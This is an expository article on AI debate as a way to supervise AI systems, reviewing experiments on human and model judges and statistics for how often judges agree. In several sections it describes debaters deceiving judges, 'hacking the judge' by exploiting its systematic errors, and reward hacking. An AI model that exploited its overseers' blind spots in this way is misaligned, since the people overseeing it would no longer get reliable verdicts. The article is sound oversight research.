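# How consistently human judges decide AI debates, and whether standardised arguments help

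## How an AI debate is judged and how agreement is measured

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less about the matter than they do gives a verdict on which answer is right. The verdict can be used to train the systems by rewarding the winner. Over many debates, both systems learn to argue in whatever way wins, so the method is useful if telling the truth is the way to win.

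Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They observed that people can often reward good behaviour they could not produce themselves, but that this stops working once the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to find. A second AI system may be able to find and point out those flaws, and the first can then reply.

The reward in this scheme depends on the judge's verdict. If two people reach opposite verdicts on the same debate, or if one person would have decided otherwise a week later, part of the reward reflects who was judging and when. Consistency is the degree to which different judges, or one judge on two occasions, give the same verdict on the same debate. It is separate from accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer. One suggestion for improving consistency is to standardise the arguments before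 they are judged, for instance by listing premises and conclusion line by line or by rewriting the text in a restricted language. Testing that suggestion requires knowing what the judges saw and how the researchers measured agreement.

### From question to verdict

In the simplest version of an AI debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning.

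Irving and colleagues illustrate AI debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objection and reply until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind, so the judge never sees a full list of considerations for either place. This process favours the truth only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the proposal's central claim is that it is.

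Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, also provides a theoretical argument by analogy. A judge restricted to fast (polynomial-time) computation who checks a single proposed answer can settle the problems in a class called NP. With optimal play, a debate lets the same judge settle the problems in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. The judge in that theorem is a mathematical function, so it always gives the same verdict on the same transcript, which human judges may not. Irving and colleagues left the question of whether people judge well enough to be tested by experiment.

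Experimenters have had to settle many details of how a debate runs. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran debates about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Most of their debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team, standing in for strong AI systems; they also ran debates with GPT-4. In a debate, the judge first reads a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and writes down a starting probability for each. The software randomly assigns one answer to each debater, and both write opening statements without seeing the other's. The judge, debater A and debater B then take turns, with up to 750 characters a turn, of which a debater may use 250 for verbatim quotations from the story. At every turn the judge updates the probabilities, comments or asks questions,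 and chooses whether to stop or accept a small penalty for another round. The judge's probabilities on stopping are the final decision.

The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends with 70% on one answer scores about −0.61 if that answer is correct and −1.84 if the other one is. Because the score is logarithmic, judges maximise their expected score by reporting their true beliefs. Leaving the penalty aside, a judge who is 70% sure can expect −0.88 by reporting 70% and −1.10 by reporting 90%. Each debater scores log₂ of the final probability on their own answer.

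In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used large language models as debaters and a more rigid format. The debates lasted three rounds, both sides wrote simultaneously, and each argument was limited to 150 words. A tool marked which quotes appeared in the story. The judge then chose an answer and gave a confidence between 55% and 95%.

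A verdict usually includes a choice of answer and a level of confidence, and judges can agree on one but not the other. Two judges who assign probabilities of 55% and 95% to the same answer pick the same winner but disagree a lot about how clear the case is. If they assign it 55% and 45% instead, they pick different winners even though their views are nearly the same.

Judges also receive different instructions. Irving and colleagues suggested the instruction "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Michael and colleagues told judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct, and did not require them to punish every exposed lie. The same debater might reasonably win under the first instruction and lose under the second.

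Experiments assign answers to debaters for convenience, but in the original proposal the debaters choose what to argue for and may even choose the same answer. The experiments in *AI safety via debate* use one honest debater and one liar, on the reasoning that if the honest debater beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tried an "open" version, in which one debater argues for the answer the same model would have given if asked directly.

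### Consultancy, and static against interactive judging

Researchers can test whether the second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system (or a person playing its part) argues for one assigned answer and the judge may question it. The judge knows that the assigned answer is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues gave the consultant twice each debater's character limit, so that a round of consultancy contained as much argument as a round of debate. They designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (the common practice of training models on people's ratings), in which a judge who cannot tell true from false rewards whatever sounds true.

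Both protocols come in static and interactive forms. In the static debates of Khan and colleagues, the human judge takes no part until the transcript is complete. In their interactive debates, the judge may comment after each round, and the debaters see the comments. Consultancy requires someone to question the consultant, so in the static form GPT-4-Turbo asks the questions, and a person then reads the transcript and decides.

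When several judges read the same static transcript and reach different verdicts, the difference must come from the judges. In an interactive debate, each judge's questions change what the debaters write next, and under Michael and colleagues' rules the judge also decides when the debate ends. Two judges who start with the same question and the same debaters therefore read different debates, so their disagreement mixes differences in judgment with differences in what they read. Something similar can happen when the same question is debated more than once. Khan and colleagues collected between four and eight judgments per question under each protocol and tested ways of pooling them, but they left open whether pooling mainly corrected for variation among judges or for variation in the debaters' skill.

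### What inconsistent verdicts do to training

Researchers already use verdicts as rewards when training models to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes debaters trained this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to critique the solutions, with a weaker language model as judge. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

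Suppose the debater with the correct answer ought to receive +1 and the opponent −1, and suppose each verdict flips with probability e, regardless of what the debaters wrote. The debater who deserves to win then receives, on average,

(1 − e)(+1) + e(−1) = 1 − 2e.

If each verdict has probability e of flipping, the average signal shrinks to 0.8 at e = 0.1, 0.4 at e = 0.3 and zero at e = 0.5. As long as e is below 0.5, the signal still points the right way, but a higher e means more verdicts are needed. The variance of a single verdict is 4e(1 − e), so bringing the standard error down to a tenth of the average signal takes about 56 verdicts at e = 0.1 and 525 at e = 0.3. Human judges make this expensive, but a large enough budget solves the problem.

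Unwanted variation of this kind is called noise, though it can have some use. Averaging noisy verdicts gives a graded score that can reflect how close the debate was. If every judge always picked the better debater, however small the margin, the loser would receive −1 for a narrow defeat as well as a heavy one. *AI safety via debate* mentions this possible benefit of noise when discussing how to correct for the advantage of moving first.

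Averaging over many judges does not remove errors that they share. If most judges favour the longer argument, the average over a thousand of them will too, and debaters will learn to write at length. The same applies to a reward predictor, a model that learns to imitate human verdicts so that people need not judge every debate. Irving and colleagues expected to need one because human time is expensive. With enough data, such a model can average out the judges' random errors, but it cannot detect an error that all of them make.

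A debater can exploit a judge's systematic errors but not its random ones, as the one experiment by Irving and colleagues illustrates. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels, and two debaters took turns revealing pixels to it. When the pixels were chosen at random, the network was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors were scattered across the digits. When debaters committed to their claims in advance and then chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The lies that succeeded were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. A network with fixed weights always gives the same verdict on the same pixels, so this judge was perfectly consistent, and its remaining errors formed a pattern that a dishonest debater could look for. Winning by exploiting a judge's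 errors is called hacking the judge.

Agreement alone does not distinguish the two kinds of error. If 70% of a large pool of judges would pick the correct answer in a debate, two judges drawn at random agree with probability 0.58 (0.7² + 0.3²). They agree just as often in a debate where only 30% would pick it. But a majority of three judges is right with probability 0.78 in the first debate and 0.22 in the second, and larger panels widen the gap. Irving and colleagues listed a majority vote among several judges as a possible remedy for belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Voting will make verdicts more accurate on questions where most judges resist the bias and less accurate where most succumb to it.

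AI judges may not avoid this problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A panel of strong models may therefore provide fewer independent opinions than it has members.

### Different judges, and the same judge twice

Two judges can disagree because they hold different standards, such as when one wants a direct quotation and the other accepts a plausible inference. They can also disagree because both are inconsistent, and each might have decided the same debate differently at another time. A single round of verdicts shows how much the judges disagree overall, but not how much of the disagreement comes from each cause.

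Suppose two judges read the same debate repeatedly, deciding independently each time, and the first chooses A 90% of the time and the second 30%. The first judge agrees with herself with probability 0.82 and the second with probability 0.58, for an average of 0.70. They agree with each other with probability 0.34 (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). The gap between 0.70 and 0.34 is 0.36, which is the square of the difference between 0.9 and 0.3, and the same relationship holds for any two probabilities. Two judges with the same probability of choosing A would show no gap, but they would still sometimes disagree if neither always gave the same verdict. An intervention that brings judges to a common standard can therefore close the gap, but to raise agreement further it must also make each judge more consistent with herself.

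Within-judge agreement is hard to measure with human judges because people remember earlier cases. For this reason, Khan and colleagues never gave a judge the same question twice. Shuffling many cases within one sitting does not fully avoid the problem. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), which compares how people and neural networks classify images, notes that human responses depend on what came just before and that errors can increase with fatigue. It recommends a separate random order for each participant. Otherwise, tired judges would all fail on the same last few cases and appear to agree about them.

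A language model keeps no memory of earlier runs, so a researcher can have it judge the same transcript repeatedly. Khan and colleagues had their model judges decide each debate twice, the second time with the two debaters' positions swapped, and found that some verdicts reversed. GPT-4-Turbo was more than 98% confident in some of these cases. Swapping tests whether position affects the verdict, which it should not. The mathematics experiment sampled eight verdicts per exchange without changing the transcript. This measures random variation but would not reveal a consistent preference for whichever answer comes first.

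Changing one's mind during a debate is different from judging inconsistently. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges revised their probabilities at each turn because they had learned something. Irving and colleagues proposed tracking these revisions to test whether a debate is settling. If every new statement still changes the judge's view substantially at the end, the debate has been too short or the method is failing.

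### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of debates on which two judges give the same verdict. Its weakness is that judges who often give the same answer will coincide often, even if neither pays attention to the debate. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the raw agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the two judges decided independently, each keeping their own overall proportions of A and B. For two answers, Pₑ is the product of the two judges' A shares plus the product of their B shares. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement exactly at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

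Consider two sets of 100 debates, each with two judges who agree on 70. The 30 disagreements split evenly, 15 in each direction.

| | Both choose A | Both choose B | Judges differ | Each judge's share of A | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.39 |
| Second set | 65 | 5 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

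In the first set, each judge chooses A in 55 debates, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Their actual agreement is 0.195 above chance, out of a possible 0.495, so kappa is 0.39. In the second set, each judge chooses A in 80 debates, so the agreement expected by chance rises to 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68, and kappa is only 0.02/0.32, or 0.06. Kappa is this low because the judges barely agree more than chance on which debates B won. In the B column, each judge picks B 20 times, but both pick it in the same debate only five times, and independent judges would do so four times on average.

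Debate experiments often have more than two judges, and the same judges rarely decide every debate. Fleiss' kappa allows for this. Each debate's score is the fraction of pairs of judges who agree. If five judges split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree, so the debate scores 0.6. A three-to-two split scores 0.4, the lowest possible score with five judges and two answers. The average score across debates takes the place of Pₒ, the observed agreement. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of all verdicts. *MultiOpEd* (2021), which describes a corpus of news editorials, gives both sets of formulas.

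According to *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020), Cohen's version assumes the same two raters throughout, while Fleiss' version lets different people rate different items, provided the number of raters per item is fixed. Fleiss' version also pools the judges' verdicts to calculate chance agreement. If one judge says A in 80% of debates and the other in 50%, chance agreement is 0.50 under Cohen's version and 0.545 under Fleiss', so Fleiss' statistic is lower for the same verdicts. The two statistics are equal when both judges say A equally often, as in the table.

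Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. *MentalMARBERT* (2026), which used it to check labels on Arabic mental-health texts, gives the formula as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the expected disagreement. For a choice between A and B, alpha barely differs from kappa; a small correction for sample size makes it 0.40 and 0.07 for the two sets above. Its advantages are that the number of judges may vary from debate to debate and that disagreement can be measured in degrees. With squared differences between confidences, a pair at 55% and 45% contributes 100 and a pair at 55% and 95% contributes 1,600, although only the first pair names different winners. The same set of answers can therefore show poor agreement on verdicts and good agreement on confidences, or the reverse.

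The acceptable value of these statistics depends on how the results will be used. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, an early argument for using kappa in research on language and dialogue, repeats this caveat from Krippendorff himself. A kappa of 0.4 might be tolerable for a training signal averaged over thousands of debates, but it would be alarming if a single verdict decided whether to deploy a system.

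### What accuracy reveals about agreement

Most debate experiments report the judges' accuracy as their main result. The rate at which two judges agree can be calculated from this if each has accuracy p on every debate and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.51 at p = 0.576 (a little better than guessing), 0.745 at p = 0.85, and 0.905 at p = 0.95. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, concludes on this basis that raw overlap mostly reflects accuracy.

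Unless two judges err independently, their accuracy does little to determine how often they agree. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 15 of 100 debates. They agree on all 100 if they are wrong on the same 15, but on only 70 if their errors never overlap, because they then disagree on the 30 debates that one of them gets wrong. In general, two judges of equal accuracy p (at least one half) can agree at any rate from 2p − 1 to 1, which follows from the bounds that Geirhos and colleagues derive. The range is 0.70 to 1 at p = 0.85 and 0.15 to 1 at p = 0.576.

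Real judges will probably agree more often than the independent value, because debates differ in difficulty. If everyone judges half of the debates correctly and judges are right 70% of the time on the other half, overall accuracy is again 0.85, but two judges who never influence each other agree on 79% of debates instead of 74.5%. The difference is twice the variance of accuracy across debates. Agreement above the independent level therefore shows that judges find the same debates hard. Finding out whether they are merely uncertain on these debates or confidently wrong together requires looking at the debates themselves.

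Geirhos and colleagues measure this by applying Cohen's kappa to whether each answer was right or wrong, and they call the result error consistency. It is easy to confuse with kappa on the verdicts, but the two values can be far apart. If A was the correct answer in every debate in the second set of 100, both judges were 80% accurate, and a kappa of 0.06 means that their errors hardly overlapped more than chance would produce. Suppose the answers are then relabelled so that the correct one is A in half of the debates and B in the other half, as experimenters do when they randomise positions. The judges still choose the same answers, but each now says A about half the time, so chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa on the verdicts rises to about 0.40. That kappa measures how well one judge's verdict predicts the other's. Error consistency, which measures how far they share mistakes, is still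 0.06. A reported kappa for debate judges is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which of the two they computed.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that error consistency is undefined when both judges are perfect, since there are no errors to compare. It also cannot reach 1 when the judges differ in accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a ceiling of (1 − d)²/(1 + d²) for two judges whose accuracies differ by d. When d is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.62, and only judges with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.4 could reach it. Judges with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.75 could reach at most 0.27, even if the weaker judge got every debate wrong that the better judge did.

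Agreement is even weaker evidence of accuracy. Two judges who agree on 90% of debates may have an average accuracy anywhere between 5% and 95%. Khan and colleagues wanted to select judges without using correct answers, which would not exist in a real application, so they reduced 30 candidates to 21 based partly on how well they agreed with one another and partly on the quality of their explanations. This is a sensible way to remove careless judges, but it would also remove a careful judge who recognised an error that the others made. Agreement among the remaining 21 is also probably higher than it would be in an unselected group.

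## What experiments with human judges have found

Most experiments with human judges have tested whether debate makes people more accurate. If the question has a known answer, one verdict per debate is enough to measure accuracy. Measuring consistency takes at least two verdicts on the same transcript, which doubles the judging time.

### Reading-comprehension debates

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two studies, one on single-turn and one on two-turn debate. They used human debaters and hard questions from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Judges could look at the passage for 90 seconds and read the debaters' arguments. Neither format significantly improved accuracy. Michael and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the exchange ended after at most one rebuttal, so debaters never had to defend a claim for long, and partly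 because judges could not question them. They also suggest that judges may have learned more from skimming the passage than from the arguments, and so paid the arguments little attention.

In their own experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges and let them ask questions and prolong the debate. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges: twelve members of the university debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student. They completed 413 sessions between February and August 2023. Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and 74% of the 96 sessions with a human consultant (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancy sessions, a difference that could be due to chance.

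Consultancy may have done so well because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge in 40% of cases.

The two most accurate judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Because the mix of judges differed between conditions, the researchers also fitted a statistical model that gives each judge a level of skill. Its estimates imply that in human debates an average judge would be right about 86% of the time, compared with 79% for a judge one standard deviation below average and 90% for one the same distance above. In consultancy with GPT-4, the same range is much wider, from 52% to 97%. These figures measure accuracy, and because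 the judges decided different debates, they don't show how often judges would agree on the same one.

Each session had a single live judge, so the experiment produced only one verdict per transcript. To see how much outcomes varied, the team debated some questions again with a different judge, which is the closest the experiment came to a repeat verdict. In human debates, the average variance of correctness within a question was 0.15, compared with 0.13 across all debates. When outcomes are either right or wrong, the chance that two differ is twice the variance. Two debates on the same question therefore produced one right and one wrong verdict about 30% of the time, which is no lower than the 26% for any two debates. The sample was small, with an average of 1.45 debates per question. Each repeat also had a new transcript, so the 30% partly reflects differences between the debates.

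These judges may also have been more alike than other judges would be, because the participants met regularly to review debates that had gone wrong and to share strategies. Their stated aim was to converge on better norms.

The judges' confidence was less reliable than their choices. In human debates, when judges were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. In the other three conditions, the average judge would have scored better by declaring 50% at the start and stopping, even though 74% to 80% of verdicts were right. Judges lost points for extra rounds and for confident mistakes, which the logarithmic score penalises heavily.

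Khan and colleagues kept the hidden story but used language models as debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and another model chose the most persuasive. The 21 human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% of the time after consultancy, and 88% after debate. Allowing judges to comment between rounds did not change their accuracy. Judges' confidence was closer to their accuracy in debate than in consultancy. When the researchers discarded verdicts below a confidence cut-off, judges were still more accurate after debate, whatever the cut-off.

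The stronger result for AI debaters is probably due to better debating, since these models were newer and the researchers had selected their arguments for persuasiveness. But it adds no evidence about how consistently human judges decide debates.

### Judges who already hold a belief

Judges in the story experiments had little reason to favour either answer before the debate began. In 91% of the sessions run by Michael and colleagues, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. People judging an AI system's claims about medicine or politics, however, will often already have an opinion.

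*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy for every type of judge. The same researchers also used language models as judges, giving them the personas of human judges. Telling the debaters the judge's persona made little difference to these models' accuracy, which was 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not.

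In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics on which people are likely to hold weaker beliefs. They picked ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false statement is that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

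The analysis covers 507 participants recruited through the platform Prolific. Each first chose between two general statements about the topic, such as whether or not supersonic aircraft exist. Those who chose the correct statement were classed as "grounded" judges, and those who chose the false one as "erroneous" judges. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next, they either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn, or questioned a single copy in a consultancy, and then chose again. Another group read a debate on one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic.

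| Condition | Verdicts counted | Right before | Right after | p (adjusted for multiple tests) | Mean confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 | 57, then 73 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 | 58, then 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 | 53, then 57 |
| Majority vote of three, debate | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 | 58, then 68 |
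| Confidence-weighted vote of three, debate | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 | 58, then 68 |

The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group in accuracy, so it had more mistakes to correct. Separating people by whether they started out right or wrong allows for this. In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong switched to the right answer, and 4 of the 38 who started out right switched away from it. In the consultancy group, 16 of the 39 who started out wrong switched to the right answer, and 18 of the 41 who started out right switched away from it. Consultancy changed more minds than debate, but about equally in both directions. It also raised confidence more.

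This is good evidence that debate moves people towards the truth, but weaker evidence that they end up judging well. After debate, 53 of 92 people were right, and the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Final accuracy was nine points higher in debate than in consultancy, with an interval for the difference from about −6 to +24 points. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among grounded judges and from 20.0% to 44.4% among erroneous judges, who began with a false general belief. The erroneous judges gained more but were still wrong more often than right.

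Carro and colleagues also tested a filter that keeps only verdicts given with at least a set level of confidence. They applied it to verdicts from people who had read a debate, including those who would later discuss it with others. Accuracy was 61.3% with no filter, 74.0% at a threshold of 75 and 75.0% at a threshold of 85, where only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. A training scheme could use such a filter to get more accurate rewards, but at the higher threshold it would have to collect about 3.6 verdicts for every one it kept, and a quarter of those kept would still be wrong. The filter also does not show whether two judges would be confident about the same debates.

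People who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than people who were more confident. This held wherever the researchers drew the line between the two groups, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Votes and discussion among judges

To test panels of judges, Carro and colleagues put people who had already read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never saw one another's answers. They then calculated what each group would have decided by majority vote and by confidence-weighted vote, in which more confident judges count for more.

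The two kinds of vote produced the largest gains in the experiment, about 19 points each. But these gains include the effect of the debate itself, because they compare a group's vote before its members read the debate with its vote afterwards. Counted individually, 19.9% of the same 216 people moved from wrong to right and 6.9% from right to wrong, a net gain of 13 points. Voting therefore added perhaps six points to the gain from reading the debate.

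The final accuracy was not exceptional either. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, about the same as the 63.0% for people in the separate human discussion condition after they had read a debate but before they discussed it. Confidence-weighted voting was right 65.3% of the time, but that is 47 groups compared with 45 for the plain majority, a difference too small to show that weighting by confidence helps.

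Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In the human discussions, two to four people talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes while a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to contribute. Accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, although mean confidence rose from 66 to 71. Only about one person in ten changed their answer, and about as many switched towards the truth as away from it.

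In another version, one person exchanged short messages with two language models, each arguing for a different statement. Human accuracy rose from 50.5% before the debate to 54.3% after it and 57.1% after the discussion, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Confidence rose from 71 to 76 during the discussion. In both versions, the discussion made people more confident without making them noticeably more accurate.

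These results have several limits. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no domain experts checked them. The questions are hard because they require unfamiliar knowledge, whereas the cases that most need oversight may require many steps of reasoning. The voting panels had at most four human members, and the researchers assembled them after the experiment from participants in three different conditions. Each participant judged only one debate. This prevented earlier debates from influencing later judgments, but it rules out comparing two judges over a series of debates or testing whether one judge is stable over time.

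### How language-model judges differed from people

Carro and colleagues ran similar experiments with language models as judges, and the models responded to debate differently. Without special instructions, most of the larger commercial models usually answered correctly even before the debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% before the debate to 78.9% afterwards, but the drop was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Two Gemini models and GPT-4o showed no significant change, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

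To recreate the split between grounded and erroneous judges, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate strengthened Claude Sonnet 4's assigned belief. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Among people with a false belief, accuracy had instead risen from 20.0% to 44.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also improved when given a false belief, from 3.5% to 20.2%.

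People's confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right, but Claude models that had been told to hold a false belief were less confident when right than when wrong. Keeping only the models' more confident verdicts would therefore have tended to keep their mistakes and discard their correct verdicts.

Some models also gave inconsistent verdicts when the order of the arguments changed. The researchers showed each debate twice, once with the argument for the true statement first and once with it second. Without any assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time in the first order and 42.4% in the second, so its verdict must have changed in at least four debates out of ten. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect when tested with assigned beliefs.

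Voting improved accuracy among human judges, but neither majority nor confidence-weighted voting significantly improved it among models. Panels of seven models did no better than panels of three. Requiring three copies of Claude to reach a consensus reduced the group's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion helped only in the larger panels that mixed models and personas, where accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

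Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. People had much to learn about these topics, whereas the models either already had the facts or had instructions to believe otherwise. A language model that matches human accuracy on average may therefore still be a poor substitute for a human judge in debate experiments, because it can respond to the same transcript in the opposite way.

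### How often agreement has been measured

None of these experiments has agreement between human judges of the same transcript as its main result. Michael and colleagues collected one verdict per transcript, so agreement cannot be calculated. Khan and colleagues measured agreement in order to select judges. Carro and colleagues used groups of three people who had read the same debate, but reported how often the groups were right, not how often their members agreed.

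Accuracy cannot fill that gap, because the experiment could have had almost any level of consistency and still produced the same accuracies. Of the 72 groups, 45 had a majority for the right answer after the debate. Suppose that 127 of the 216 people in them (59%) were right individually. Then ten more groups were unanimously right than unanimously wrong, but the total number of unanimous groups could be anything from 10 to 64. Two members of the same group would have agreed 43% of the time if 10 groups were unanimous, and 93% of the time if 64 were.

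The only pairwise agreement rate Carro and colleagues report is for language models. In the mixed discussions, the two models in a room gave the same answer 36.0% of the time before the debate, and 33.7% of the time both after the debate and after the discussion. The researchers had instructed the two models to hold opposite beliefs, so these rates don't show how often people would agree.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compares people's judgments of COVID-19 claims with those of language models given the same debates or consultancies. Without personas, models agreed with people 67.9% of the time after debate and 52.2% after consultancy. Giving the model a persona raised agreement to 64.7% in consultancy but left it about the same in debate, at 66.1%. The researchers conclude that debate captures the diversity of human judgment without personalisation. A simpler possible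 explanation is that debate makes both judges more accurate, which would raise agreement even if their mistakes were unrelated. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time and err independently would agree 68% of the time, almost exactly the figure for debate without personas.

A smaller test comes from *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (2024), which uses debates to rank models. Three student volunteers each judged 50 debates between two sizes of the model Llama 2. They matched the study's earlier verdicts in 43, 41 and 38 cases, or 81.3% overall. If all three read the same 50 debates, the two who matched most often must have agreed with each other on between 34 and 48 of them, and the two who matched least often on between 29 and 47. Agreement between two students could therefore have been as low as 58% or as high as 96%, depending on whether they differed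 from the earlier verdicts in the same debates.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used a design much better suited to the question. Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 six-turn Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people independently rated each debate, choosing a winner and scoring the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities, such as clarity, evidence and originality. There was no factual answer to check the raters' choice of winner against, so their consistency can be studied separately from accuracy.

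The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by mean score. It generally scored higher than people on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most measures of substance. Raters could produce averages like these whether they agreed often or rarely. A win rate near one half could result if all five raters agreed on every debate and chose each side about half the time, or if they split three to two every time, in which case any two raters would agree only 40% of the time on average. Raters could also score the separate dimensions consistently but disagree about the winner, for example if they all found one side clearer but gave clarity different weight.

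Belluzzo and colleagues also found that raters' own opinions tended to shift towards the side they had chosen as the winner, whether that was a person or the model. A vote for the better debater may therefore partly reflect which side persuaded the rater, so raters who started with different opinions could disagree about who won.

Debate experiments could borrow a method for measuring agreement from research on single speeches. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tests language models as judges on a set of debate speeches, each rated by 15 people. To measure human agreement, the researchers find every pair of people who rated at least 50 of the same speeches, calculate a weighted kappa for each pair, and average the results. Weighted kappa corrects for chance like ordinary kappa, but it treats small differences between ratings as less serious than large ones. The researchers then replace one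 member of each pair with a language model and repeat the calculation on the same speeches, which holds the model to the same standard as the person it replaced.

This method needs people who judge many of the same items, so it doesn't work for an experiment in which each participant judges only one debate. Fleiss' kappa would still work for the groups of three, because it allows different people to judge each debate. Carro and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could calculate the kappa without running a new experiment.

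## Why judges of the same debate disagree

Two judges can read the same transcript and reach different verdicts for several reasons, and even a well-measured agreement rate doesn't show which ones apply. The judges may have started with different beliefs, understood a key word differently or applied different standards for winning. The style of the arguments may have swayed one judge more than the other. One may have skimmed the passage that mattered, or the evidence may not settle the question. Several of these causes can act in the same debate, but they need different remedies. Standardising arguments changes only the text that judges read, so it works best on disagreement caused by that text.

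### Prior belief

*For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role...* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, *Cognition*, 2026) describes three experiments on political arguments. In the first, participants rated how true they thought eight claims were, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States. They then rated the quality of one argument about each claim. Good arguments gave strong statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but whether an argument matched their beliefs affected their ratings roughly three times as much as its quality did.

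Asking people for their opinions first might have encouraged them to rate arguments by those opinions, so half of the participants in the second experiment rated the arguments first. The results were the same. The third experiment included arguments that gave evidence for both sides. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order but reached opposite conclusions. Hedrih reports that participants on each side gave higher ratings to the version that ended with their own side's conclusion.

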